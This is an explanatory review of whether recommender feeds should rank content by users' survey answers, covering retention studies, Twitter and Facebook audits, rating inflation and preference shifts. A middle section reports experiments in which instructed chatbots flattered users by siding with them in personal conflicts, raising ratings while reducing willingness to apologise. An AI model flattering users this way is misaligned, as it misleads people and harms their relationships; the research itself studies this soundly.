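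Kuaishou's latest work supports this. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (Shao, Yu and colleagues, July 2026) examines cases in which behavioral signals contradict each other, as when the ranker predicts that a user will finish a video but not like it. Ordinary training weights all pairs of videos equally, so the ranker learns mostly from easy pairs on which the signals agree. The new method estimates the uncertainty of each score and puts more weight on the difficult pairs.

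Across 3 million samples, this uncertainty correlated at 0.65 with the gap between the orders implied by behavior and by questionnaire answers. When the researchers added the method to Kuaishou's questionnaire-trained model, the share of offline cases in which a satisfying video came first rose from 48% to 53%. The improvement came from using behavioral data better, without collecting more answers. Seven-day live tests showed more viewing and slightly higher retention, but Shao and colleagues report no live questionnaire results, so it is unclear whether users became more satisfied.

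The retention gains in all this work are tiny. If Kuaishou's measure counts days of use, an increase of 0.042% means that someone who opens the app five days a week would use it on one extra day about every nine years. Such gains can matter to a company with hundreds of millions of users, but they are weak evidence of how much better the feed is for any one user.

### A question that predicts whether users return

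Meta has also looked for a survey question that predicts retention. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, compared three questions about videos on a large social media platform:

- how likely the user was to return to the platform for more posts like this one (63,708 answers);
- how far the video matched the user's interests (58,872 answers);
- whether the video was worth the user's time (76,263 answers).

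The answers came from users in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. A separate sample of users saw each question immediately after a video, whether or not they had skipped it. The researchers weighted the answers to adjust for differences between people who respond and people who don't.

The three questions measure related but different things. When the researchers compared users' average answers within types of content, intent to return had a correlation of 0.63 with "worth your time" and 0.58 with interest. Intent to return was closer to "worth your time" for learning, motivation and do-it-yourself videos, and closer to interest for celebrities, technology and fashion.

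Bakhshi and colleagues then tried to predict which users would return the next day and watch more than a minimal number of videos. The basic model used each user's engagement over the past four weeks, activity that day, reactions to the video, age group and time on the platform. The researchers added one survey answer at a time to this model.

| Information used | Correct predictions, all users | Correctly ordered pairs, all users | Correct predictions, users with little history | Correctly ordered pairs, users with little history |
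|---|---|---|---|---|
| No survey | 78.0% | 83.0% | 73.0% | 63.0% |
| Intent to return | 83.0% | 86.0% | 76.0% | 70.0% |
| Worth your time | 78.0% | 82.8% | 73.2% | 63.2% |
| Interest | 78.2% | 83.8% | 73.1% | 63.5% |

Only intent to return made a significant difference. It helped especially in ranking users the platform knew little about. For these users, answering "very likely" raised the predicted chance of returning by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did.

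This result is less useful for ranking than it appears, because a person's answer can predict retention without measuring what the video contributed to it. Someone who plans to spend tomorrow hiking without a phone may say they are unlikely to return, however good the video was, and someone who opens the app every day may say "very likely" after a mediocre one. The basic model's data on past use reduce this problem, but they don't include a person's plans.

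A live test avoids the difficulty because the platform changes which videos people see and measures who comes back. Bakhshi and colleagues trained a simple model to predict whether users would say they were likely to return, excluding neutral answers. Its inputs included predicted engagement, facts about the content and signs of negative feedback. Videos with a predicted probability above 0.76 got a fixed boost. Those below 0.38 got a penalty that grew as the probability fell, and the scores of those in between did not change.

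The fixed boost limits the pressure on the model, because a video gains nothing from raising its prediction from 0.77 to 0.99. This also limits how much good the prediction can do. After 14 days, the results were:

| Outcome | Change, with 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% ± 0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169% ± 0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188% ± 0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36% ± 0.11 |
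| Negative feedback | −1.53% ± 0.10 |
| "Not interested" | −2.6% ± 1.3 |

(The study calls these differences percentage points, but sessions per user is not a percentage, so they are more likely to be relative changes.)

The effect on sessions is barely distinguishable from zero, while the falls in reports and negative feedback are much clearer. However, those falls are not entirely independent evidence for the survey question, because the model also uses signs of negative feedback to make its predictions. A ranker that pushes down videos with such signs should reduce complaints even if the survey adds nothing. A fairer comparison would have been with a feed that used the same signs without the survey. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern short-term return and do not establish longer-term value to users.

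### Choosing a question for its results

The freedom to ask about almost anything also lets platforms choose the question whose answers best suit them.

Meta's comparison shows a risk of choosing survey questions by how well they predict retention. Of the three questions, "worth your time" is the closest to a question about value, but it added nothing to predictions of next-day return. A platform that kept only the best predictor would drop it. The question may have failed because the answers are poor evidence of value, or because people return the next day for other reasons.

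When people say they intend to return, they are predicting their own behavior, which they may not endorse. A smoker can truthfully say that they are very likely to buy another pack and wish that they weren't. Someone who regrets hours of watching celebrity videos could also say that they are very likely to come back for more, and that answer would count in the videos' favor if it were used to train a model.

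Choosing questions by retention also weakens the main argument for surveys, which is that they contain information about value that behavior does not. If the platform keeps only answers that predict behavior, it discards some of that information, and predicted satisfaction becomes an indirect estimate of retention.

Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but others did not, and the result depended on the survey's wording and on how the platform defined retention. In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of such a link. Yu and colleagues have since reported that an improvement to TikTok's model raised long-term retention by 0.01%. They also report a strong correlation between the share of survey respondents who like their videos and the number of daily users, but something else, such as a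 popular event, could raise both.

A platform can also choose a question to justify a change it already wants to make. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that supports a controversial intervention. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company adopted "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. An internal document described the question as a way to support models that would demote unwanted content.

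Platforms have good reason to check a question against existing measures of quality, because if people's answers have no relation to whether a post is spam or a hoax, the question may be badly worded. But once a platform has selected a question for this correlation, it can't cite the correlation as independent evidence of what users want. If it tries twenty wordings and only one leads users to condemn the posts it hoped to remove, announcing that "users told us" these posts were bad would be misleading, because it would accurately report the answers to one wording but omit the other nineteen.

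### Long-run return as a judge

Some researchers would rather track whether people keep coming back over a long period than survey them. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) build on the model of an impulsive and a reflective self. They argue that impulse may bring people back for a short time, but they tend to return in the long run only if the platform is useful to them.

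In their model, each visit to the platform raises the chance of further visits, and the effect fades with time. Moreish content has an effect that fades quickly, while useful content has one that fades slowly. The expected number of visits per day is:

base rate + sum over past visits of [a₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂s)]

Here s is the number of days since a past visit. That visit will eventually trigger a₁ extra visits directly through impulse and a₂ through usefulness. The impulse effect fades at rate β₁, and the usefulness effect fades at the slower rate β₂.

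An example with invented numbers shows why the length of a test matters. Suppose a visit full of moreish videos triggers 0.3 extra visits, with β₁ = 2 per day, and a visit full of useful videos triggers 0.45, with β₂ = 0.1 per day.

| Days after the visit | Extra visits from moreish videos | Extra visits from useful videos |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 14 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 30 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

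The moreish videos look about six times better when judged by next-day retention, but the useful videos are slightly ahead after two weeks and clearly ahead after a month. If real users behave like this, a platform that chooses its survey question by next-day retention could choose the wrong one, and a 14-day test might be too short to reveal the mistake.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a platform can separate the two effects using only records of when people visited and what they saw. The platform can then rank videos by their estimated usefulness, which gave users much more utility in simulations than ranking by engagement. But the simulated users behaved as the method assumes, so the simulations show that the method can work when its assumption holds but don't test whether real people behave that way.

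The assumption fails most clearly for addiction, which the model excludes by design. A person with a lasting compulsion returns for years, and the method would count this as usefulness. People may also stay on a platform because their friends or customers are there, whatever they think of the feed. Asking these users directly about value could be more informative than any record of their visits.

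Whether people keep returning over the long run is still a useful check on a survey. If a platform starts ranking by predicted satisfaction and ratings rise while people gradually stop visiting, something is probably wrong with the ratings. An increase in visits is harder to interpret, because people can return either because they find the platform useful or because they feel compelled to.

### Weak effects on satisfaction and well-being

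A platform can also ask people about their overall experience or their lives. Ranking changes have rarely had clear effects on the answers.

Cunningham and colleagues collected several examples from Facebook, which changed its ranking in 2018 to favor what it called meaningful social interactions. In one test, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%, but in other large surveys the effects on satisfaction with the feed were barely significant or not significant. An internal document described such measures as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions." A survey of 100,000 people compared users of the new feed with a group that had gone without the changes for six months and found no difference in general well-being.

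The survey behind that last result had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.018 standard deviations if the two groups were of equal size, so any average effect was probably very small. Cunningham and colleagues report that even significant ranking changes have typically moved broad measures such as well-being and political polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations. If life satisfaction on a ten-point scale has a standard deviation of 2, a change of that size is less than a tenth of a point.

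Most of these experiments tested changes to the feed other than ranking by predicted answers, so they don't show that ranking by predicted satisfaction has no effect on well-being. They do suggest that improving people's answers about videos will seldom measurably improve their well-being, which also depends on health, money, work and other people. Narrower outcomes are easier to change. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, for example, negative social comparison fell by 2% while general well-being stayed the same.

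Averages can also hide larger effects on a few people. An average change of a tenth of a point could be a full point for a tenth of users and none for the rest. A feed full of diet videos may be harmless to most people but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. An experiment that changes the feed for only some users also misses effects that come through other people's behavior, such as what creators choose to make.

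Short trials can even show the opposite of the long-term effect. Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer quality measures, such as penalties for clickbait. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. If Facebook had stopped the experiment after a month, it would have concluded that the quality measures were bad for business.

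Of the satisfaction tests with a reported length, Google's was the longest, at a little over a month. Twitter showed that longer trials are possible by keeping a random group of users on a mostly chronological feed from 2016 onward, and researchers were still learning from it in 2022. A comparable trial of predicted satisfaction would keep some users on a feed without it for at least a year, then ask them and the other users how they felt about their time on the platform and about their lives.

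## What kinds of content earn high ratings in the moment

A platform that ranks by predicted satisfaction will show more of whatever people rate highly, so whether users would be better off in a long trial depends partly on what that content is. People say they don't want much of the angry content that engagement ranking promotes. But they also give high ratings to content that agrees with them, even when the agreement does harm.

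### Three timelines on Twitter

The most detailed evidence comes from *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), an audit of Twitter a few months before it became X. The researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. For each participant, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Some people took part up to four times, which produced 1,730 pairs of timelines.

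Participants saw both sets of tweets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter (yes, no or indifferent), what emotions the author seemed to express, and how the tweet made them feel. If a tweet was political, they also said which way it leaned, whether its author was hostile to the opposing side, and whether it made them think better or worse of each side.

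The researchers then built a third timeline from the ten tweets that each participant most wanted to see, breaking ties at random. The table compares the engagement and stated-preference rankings with a timeline of the newest tweets, and gives the differences in standard deviations across participants.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking | Ranking by stated preference |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.11 |
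| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.10 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 | +0.44 |
| Partisanship (how far tweets lean either way) | +0.24 | +0.04 |
| Authors' hostility to the opposing side | +0.24 | +0.05 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 | +0.09 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 |
| Wish to see such tweets | +0.06 | +1.11 |

Engagement ranking was hardly better than recency at finding tweets people wanted. Users wanted the political tweets it chose less than the newest political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet engagement ranking gets people to look at many more tweets. Cunningham and colleagues report that users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts per day than those with a ranked feed.

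Ranking by stated preference removed most of the extra anger and partisanship, but left both slightly above their level in the newest tweets. About half the tweets available for the third timeline came from engagement ranking, so ten chosen at random would have shown roughly half of engagement ranking's effects, or about 0.24 for authors' anger and 0.12 for partisanship. Choosing tweets by participants' answers reduced these to 0.11 and 0.04. The large figure in the last row is expected, because the researchers used that answer to choose the third timeline's tweets.

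The tweets readers asked for were calmer, but they did not improve readers' view of political opponents. By the same rough comparison, they lowered it by 0.10, while ten random tweets would have lowered it by about 0.09.

### Whose hostility disappears

Compared with engagement ranking, ranking by stated preference reduced partisanship mainly by removing tweets from the other political side, and reduced hostility mainly by removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side made up 34% of political tweets under engagement ranking and 33% under stated preference.

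This differs from what people say about social media in general. Milli and colleagues cite a survey by Rathje and colleagues in which American adults said platforms should not amplify divisive content. Someone can sincerely hold that view and still want to see a particular tweet that mocks the other party, and a survey about individual items records only the second preference.

A small change to the ranking cut the share of political tweets attacking the other side from 33% to 17%. Milli and colleagues scored a tweet 1 if the reader wanted it, 0 if the reader was indifferent and −1 if the reader didn't want it, then subtracted 0.5 if it was hostile to the opposing side. A hostile tweet the reader wanted still ranked above any tweet the reader was indifferent to, so the penalty only changed the order of tweets the reader had rated the same. Authors' anger was slightly lower and readers' view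 of the other side slightly better than with the newest tweets, and participants got just as many tweets they wanted.

The change did not reduce satisfaction because a question with three possible answers produces many ties. Exact ties would be rare with a satisfaction model, which might give two tweets scores of 0.71 and 0.72. A platform would then have to decide how much predicted satisfaction to give up for a less hostile tweet.

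Showing people less toxic content may reduce their enjoyment only slightly. Northwestern University (2026) reported an experiment that compared an engagement feed and a chronological feed with a third feed, which ranked very frequent posters lower and made toxic posts less likely and constructive dialogue more likely. The study covered about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before.

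### How far the Twitter result reaches

The third timeline involved very little selection. The two original timelines of ten tweets each shared 2.35 tweets on average, which left about eighteen different tweets to choose from. Picking ten out of eighteen gives a KL divergence of about 0.6, compared with 2.3 for showing the top 10% of a large pool. A platform chooses from far more tweets, which might include plenty of civil ones from the other side that readers would welcome, or enough attacks on the other side to fill the whole timeline.

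The researchers also ranked tweets by people's actual answers, whereas a platform would have to predict nearly all of them. If the predictions had a correlation of 0.2 with the answers, and their errors were unrelated to anger, ranking by them would achieve about a fifth of the improvement over ten random tweets. Authors' anger would fall from 0.24 to about 0.21, rather than the 0.11 achieved with actual answers. Several platforms told the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues that the same survey model performed differently on different subjects, such as cats and politics. One correlation for a whole platform may therefore not apply to political posts.

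Participants were younger than Twitter users overall, and 77% of them leaned left. They also judged which tweets were hostile, and people may be slower to notice hostility in tweets they like. Milli and colleagues checked the effects of engagement ranking by having GPT-4, a language model, label the tweets too, and found similar results. That check did not cover the timeline built from participants' preferences, where such a bias would matter most.

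In the journal version, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) conclude that giving more weight to stated preferences could improve online discussion, but that the trade-offs need more study. The audit supports this cautious conclusion because people's answers differed from their engagement in a mostly helpful direction, but under far weaker selection than a real feed applies.

### The opposite result for race and religion

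The preference for one's own side does not extend to every kind of group. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) studied race on Facebook in the United States and religion on Facebook in India. They expected engagement ranking to favor users' own groups more than users' stated preferences would, because platforms learn from many snap decisions, which tend to be more prejudiced than careful ones.

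In the American audit, 662 people shared their screens while assistants recorded the first 60 posts in their feeds. Participants rated each post by a person on a scale from 1 ("can skip") to 7 (definitely want to see it). When two posts had the same rating, Facebook placed the one by someone of the participant's own race 1.19 positions higher on average. Among 200 Indian users, it placed posts by people of the user's own religion, Hindu or Muslim, 1.11 positions higher.

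For 104 of the Americans, the researchers also recorded the ten posts each person had most recently reacted to or commented on.

| Ten posts per person | Share by someone of the same race |
|---|---|
| Most wanted, according to ratings | 44.7% |
| Shown first by Facebook | 50.5% |
| Most recently reacted to or commented on | 59.9% |

Ranking by stated preference would therefore have shown these users more posts by friends of other races, but on Twitter it showed people fewer tweets from the other political side.

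Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty is partly a deliberate preference, which seems plausible. Someone who dislikes a party's views may also dislike tweets that express them, whereas a friend's race usually has nothing to do with whether a holiday photograph is worth seeing. If so, surveys tend to remove a racial bias that users don't endorse while keeping a political bias that they do.

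Another possibility is that people are ashamed to admit a racial preference but not a political one. Agan and colleagues doubt this, because participants didn't know the study was about race. When the researchers asked fifty of them to guess its purpose, none mentioned race.

They also tested the effect of haste directly by having 981 people choose films recommended by strangers. The researchers randomly assigned the strangers names that suggested a race and gender. People who had five minutes and a fast-moving countdown clock favored recommendations from their own group by 3.1 percentage points. Those who had fifteen minutes favored them by 1.4 points, a difference that could be due to chance. But a second experiment, with 753 white men, found no clear preference in either condition (0.5 points for the hurried group and 0.8 for the others), so the evidence that haste increases the bias is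 mixed.

If haste does matter, it affects surveys too. Participants in both audits gave their ratings in a research session, with nothing else to watch, but someone who taps a star between two videos may answer almost as automatically as they scroll, so their rating may carry some of the same biases as a click.

### Replies that take the user's side

A tweet that attacks the other party flatters its readers only indirectly. Experiments on direct flattery have mostly used chatbots, which can tell people that they personally are in the right. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans on how such replies affect people. The paper uses "sycophancy" to mean excessive agreement or flattery. An earlier version (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) included two of the experiments.

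In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In each case, the forum's users had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either sided with that person or agreed with the forum. One experiment also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI.

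In the third experiment, 800 participants each recalled a dispute from their own life and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable," and the other to treat them as the opposite. Participants answered questions about the conflict and the chatbot in the same sitting.

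The table shows how much the flattering reply changed the answers, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Answer | Imagined quarrel, style varied | Imagined quarrel, source varied | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

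Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Half of those who had read the flattering reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read the critical reply. Writing a letter is closer to behavior than stating an intention, but nobody sent the letters, and the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory.

People gave higher ratings to replies that made them less willing to put things right, so ranking by these ratings would favor the wrong replies. But the effect on any single rating was modest. In the experiment on real conflicts, the reported margin of error implies that quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If ratings are normally distributed, a random person who talked to the flattering chatbot would give a higher rating than a random person who talked to the critical one about 59% of the time.

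A platform could not remove flattery's half-point advantage by collecting more ratings, because averaging reduces only the random variation between people.

The experiments' main weakness is the lack of a neutral condition. They compare a reply that takes the user's side with one that condemns the user, and people may have rated the second lower because they disliked the condemnation, not because they liked flattery. A tactful reply that explained the other person's point of view might have been rated as highly as the flattering one. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply because people often took neutrality as approval.

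The forum's verdict is also sometimes wrong. In a real conflict, the user may have been justified, and then being more willing to apologize would not be an improvement. This objection applies less to the first two experiments, because many readers had agreed that the person was in the wrong.

### What carries over to feeds

A feed can detect that a viewer likes videos about selfish relatives, even if it has no data on the viewer's quarrel with a sister. Among millions of videos, some will say exactly what the viewer wants to hear.

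The effect does not seem to depend on talking to a machine. Participants rated the reply's quality 0.64 points higher when they believed that a person, rather than an AI, had written it, but it changed their judgment of the quarrel by about the same amount either way. A warmer tone made no clear difference to their judgment, which suggests that a dry video from a supposed expert could flatter people as effectively as a friendly one.

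Viewers may not recognize flattery. Participants often described the chatbot that agreed with them as "objective" or "fair." In the experiment that varied the source, flattery affected people more when they considered the source objective. If a survey asked viewers whether a video was fair, they might therefore rate flattering videos highly too.

The effect is probably a different size on a feed. Participants had asked for advice about their own conduct or imagined doing so, and the reply addressed them directly. A viewer who scrolls past a video on a similar subject has less reason to apply it to their own life. But a feed can show someone dozens of such videos in a week, while the experiments cover only one reply or conversation. The experiments support the claim that when content takes people's side, they can approve of it without benefiting from it, but they don't measure how often this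 happens on a feed.

### The peak, the end and the length

Even a rating given right after a video depends on memory, because the viewer is judging an experience that is over. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues found that people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its final moments, a pattern they called the peak-end rule. How long the experience lasted has very little effect on the judgment.

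In their best-known experiment, from 1993, people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water became slightly less cold. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, most people chose the second, even though it included all the pain of the first and some more.

A simple version of the rule averages the peak and the end. Suppose a viewer's enjoyment of a ten-minute cooking lesson stays at 6 out of 10. Another ten-minute video is dull for eight minutes, at 3, then has one minute at 9 and a last minute at 8.

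| Video | Average enjoyment | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|
| Steady lesson, 10 minutes | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Late payoff, 10 minutes | 4.1 | 8.5 |
| Late payoff with 10 more dull minutes | 3.6 | 8.5 |

The video with the late payoff would get the higher rating, and adding ten dull minutes in the middle would not change that. A creator could therefore pad a video to gain watch time without lowering its rating. Real ratings won't follow the rule exactly, since some viewers would leave during the dull part and others would be annoyed by it.

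When the question appears also affects the ratings. Viewers asked early in the video, as on Kuaishou, would answer before reaching a disappointing ending, and viewers asked right after the video might give the ending too much weight.

The rule creates a more serious problem for the end-of-visit surveys that Kleinberg and colleagues proposed. If people give little weight to length when they look back, they may report being happy with a two-hour visit because the last video was funny. Before asking, the platform could show them how long they had been watching.

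### What changes by the following week

Some people change their opinion of a video after they have time to think or see its effects. A viewer may try a recipe and find that it doesn't work, or realize that an argument made them angry for no good reason. In *YouTube Regrets* (2021), Mozilla collected 3,362 videos that volunteers were sorry to have watched, and YouTube had recommended 71% of them. This shows that regret occurs, but not how many stars the volunteers would have given the videos at the time.

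Cunningham and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 remark that people engage more with content close to the limits of Facebook's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content." In such cases, asking people soon after they view the content may be enough to reveal the problem. But Zuckerberg was comparing people's behavior with their answers, and comparing their early answers with later ones would require different data.

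The best test would have the same people rate the same content twice, for instance right after watching and again a week later. The audits of Twitter and Facebook and the experiments on flattery collected only one rating of each item from each person, so they can't show whether people who rated a flattering reply highly would have thought less of it later, such as after a friend stopped calling them.

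Such a test would have to separate real changes of mind from chance. Suppose that ratings average 3.8 stars and that people's first and second ratings of the same videos have a correlation of 0.5. Videos that got five stars the first time would then be expected to average:

3.8 + 0.5 × (5 − 3.8) = 4.4

This drop of 0.6 stars would occur even if nobody's settled opinion had changed, because some of the five-star ratings came from passing moods. Comparing kinds of content is more useful. If five-star videos about celebrity feuds fell to 3.6 and five-star cooking lessons only to 4.5, people would have changed their opinion of the feuds much more. The researchers would also need a group that gave only the later rating, because people who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent.

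### Asking later, or asking for a comparison

Supporters of surveys can reply that platforms don't have to ask for ratings immediately. YouTube's 2017 question about videos from the past week gave viewers some time to reconsider. A platform could also show people two videos they had watched and ask which they were gladder to have seen. Someone who gave five stars to both a feud and a cooking lesson would then have to choose between them, which would help because almost all ratings tend to be fours and fives.

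Asking people to rate a video a week later, or to compare two videos, yields fewer usable answers than asking right after a video. Suppose that half the people who would answer right away would also answer a week later, and that 30% of those remember the video well enough to judge it. The platform would get 15 usable answers for every 100 it would have gotten right away. A comparison requires people to remember two videos, and if the chance of remembering each is independently 30%, only 9% would remember both. The videos people remember are also not typical, since people remember shocking clips longer than pleasant ones.

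Whether a delay is worth these costs depends on what the platform wants to estimate. Suppose viewers overrate a certain kind of video by 0.5 stars right after watching and by only 0.1 a week later. Immediate answers have a standard deviation of 1, and errors of memory raise this to 1.3 for the later ones. The expected squared error of the average rating is:

overrating² + standard deviation² / number of answers

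| What the platform estimates | Immediate answers | Squared error | Later answers | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of video | 100 | 0.26 | 15 | 0.12 |
| A single video | 20 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.57 |

Later ratings are better than immediate ones for judging a whole category but worse for judging a single video, so a platform could use both. Agan and colleagues propose using a small sample of stated preferences to learn which kinds of content people engage with more than they want to, and then correcting the ranking. A platform could use a small sample of later ratings in the same way to correct immediate ones. If the sample showed that feud videos lose 0.4 more stars than other videos after a week, the platform could subtract 0.4 from the predicted rating of every feud video without collecting a later rating for each one.

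Asking for a rating a week later helps only if people have found out by then what was wrong with the content. A week is long enough to discover that a recipe fails. But in the experiments, flattering replies made people more confident that they were right and less willing to contact the other person, who might have told them otherwise. Someone who never hears the other side may still give the reply the same high rating after a week.

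## How the standard behind a rating changes over time

A person's opinion of one video can change within a week, and over months or years the standard by which people rate every video can change too. Suppose that a lesson on tuning a guitar averages 3.9 stars in January and 4.1 in December, although nobody has edited it. This is rating drift, a change over time in the answers people give to content of the same quality. It has four possible causes:

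1. People use the scale differently, and give four stars where they would once have given three.
2. People compare the lesson with what they have lately seen, and the other videos have become worse.
3. People's tastes have changed, and they now enjoy guitar lessons more.
4. Different people are answering the survey.

The causes are hard to separate. Koren points out in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* that tastes, products and customers all change at once and influence each other, and that often only a few data points reveal each change.

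### Stars that lose their value

The clearest evidence that people change how they use a rating scale comes from an online labor market where employers rate freelancers from one to five stars. Filippas, Horton and Golden found in *Reputation Inflation* (2020) that the average rating there rose from 3.74 in early 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of perfect ratings rose from 33% to 85%. Ratings also rose in four other marketplaces, including one for renting homes.

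The workers might simply have improved, so the researchers compared the stars with employers' written comments. They trained a model on early comments to predict the stars from the text, then applied it to later ones. In the quarterly averages they used for this, the stars rose from 3.96 to 4.86, but the comments implied a rise to only 4.25. The share of the increase that came from lower standards was therefore:

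(4.86 − 4.25) / (4.86 − 3.96) ≈ 68%

Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. It is uncertain how much of the rise in ratings came from lower standards. *Reputation in the Long-Run*, an earlier version of the study, put the share at 35–45% or more. Comments can become inflated too, which would make any estimate based on them too low.

Filippas and colleagues think employers inflate ratings mainly because they don't want to hurt workers. Once nearly everyone has five stars, four stars looks like a warning, so a kind employer gives five. For several months the platform also asked employers for a private rating that workers and other employers could not see. Private ratings fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose. In March 2015 the platform began publishing averages of the private ratings, batched to hide who gave which score.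 Private ratings then started to rise too, while the comments changed little.

This motive is weaker on a feed. Filippas and colleagues expect less inflation when people rate products such as movies, because a low rating does not harm someone they have dealt with. Survey answers about a video are also private. But viewers might become more generous if they learned that their answers help decide which creators get an audience. Standards can fall by more than half a star, as they did in the labor market, but that evidence does not show that they have done so on feeds.

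Average ratings can be high without drift. In 2009, YouTube's *Five Stars Dominate Ratings* reported that the overwhelming majority of YouTube videos had five stars, because people mostly rated videos they loved. Item-level surveys reach more typical viewers, yet most answers are still fours and fives. These high ratings make drift harder to see, since someone who already gives five stars can't give more when their standards fall.

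Some platforms have responded by adding more positive answers to their rating scales. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 YouTube survey whose answers ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding," with three grades of good in between. Such a scale separates good videos from excellent ones, but changing the scale means new ratings can't be compared directly with those from earlier years. Netflix's average rating jumped from about 3.4 stars to above 3.6 in early 2004, which course slides from UC San Diego attribute to a change in the interface.

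### Comparing with what came before

Health researchers have studied changing standards for decades, because they ask patients to rate their own quality of life again and again. They use the term response shift for a change in what a person's answers mean. Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, describe three forms, each of which could occur on a feed:

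- Recalibration is a change in the person's internal standard, as when a viewer comes to expect more of a cooking video.
- Reprioritization is a change in what matters most, as when the viewer starts to care more about clear instructions than about jokes.
- Reconceptualization is a change in what the person takes the question to be about, as when "satisfied" comes to mean "learned something" instead of "had fun."

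Researchers can detect recalibration with the "then-test," in which people rate their earlier state again. Suppose a patient rates their fatigue at 5 out of 10 before chemotherapy and 6 afterward, then looks back and rates the earlier fatigue at 3. Fatigue rose by one point according to the original ratings, but by three points according to the patient's present standard. The method depends on memory, so forgetting may explain part of the difference between the two ratings of the earlier fatigue.

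Sawatzky and colleagues found that 130 of 150 studies detected response shift, though in only 16% of the individual effects tested. The typical recalibration was between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations. If survey ratings on a feed have a standard deviation of one star, a shift of that size would move the average by 0.2 to 0.3 stars. A serious illness probably changes people's standards more than a new ranking formula does, so the shift in feed ratings could be much smaller.

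Response shift can change what researchers conclude. *Impact of response shift on change in patient-reported outcomes* (Verdam, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) found that accounting for response shift altered the size or statistical significance of a change, or a decision based on it, in 61 of the 89 studies that gave enough information. In one study of adolescents, the adjustment turned an apparent decline in mood into an improvement. Few studies reported an effect on decisions, such as whether a treatment works, but most did not examine this.

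According to *Response shifting*, a 2026 synthesis of interviews and other qualitative research, patients adjust the standard they use to rate their health by comparing their current health with their past health, with that of sicker people, and with what they expected. On a video feed, the platform chooses most of the videos that users compare each new one with.

When viewers judge videos against what they are used to, their ratings tend to hide changes in quality. Suppose a platform improves its videos so that the average rating jumps from 4.0 to 4.4, and viewers then raise their standards by half as much. The average settles at 4.2, and an unchanged old video that used to get 4.0 now gets 3.8. If the videos get worse instead, the average partly recovers as viewers learn to expect less. Comparison can therefore push ratings up or down, unlike reputation inflation, which pushes them up.

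It is also hard to tell a change in someone's standard from a real change in how they feel. People with a disability generally rate their quality of life higher than others imagine they would. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* explains that patients do adapt, physically and psychologically, but that using the scale differently can produce similar answers. An engineer can check a thermometer against a more accurate one, but *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* points out that self-reports have no such outside standard, because each person judges by their own.

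### When the feed changes what people like

A recommender can raise satisfaction by finding videos that suit a person's tastes or by changing those tastes. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to predict such changes before a platform launches a new recommender.

They train a model on records of what past recommenders offered and what users chose. The model estimates a user's preferences at each moment, assuming people are more likely to choose items they value more. It then simulates how the user would respond to a new recommender. The recommender offers some items, the simulated user picks one, the model updates its estimate of the user's preferences, and the cycle repeats.

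Nobody can observe real people's preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on artificial users whose preferences they knew. Each user's preference was a direction, like a compass bearing, and the users began near 130 degrees. Over time, the users adopted preferences they expected the feed to satisfy. Users whose preferences pointed in certain directions chose less randomly, which made them easier to please.

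One recommender maximized the value of the next item, and another planned ahead. The researchers measured the value of what users consumed by the preferences users had at the time, by their original preferences, and by the preferences they would have formed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by original preferences | Value by preferences formed under random recommendations |
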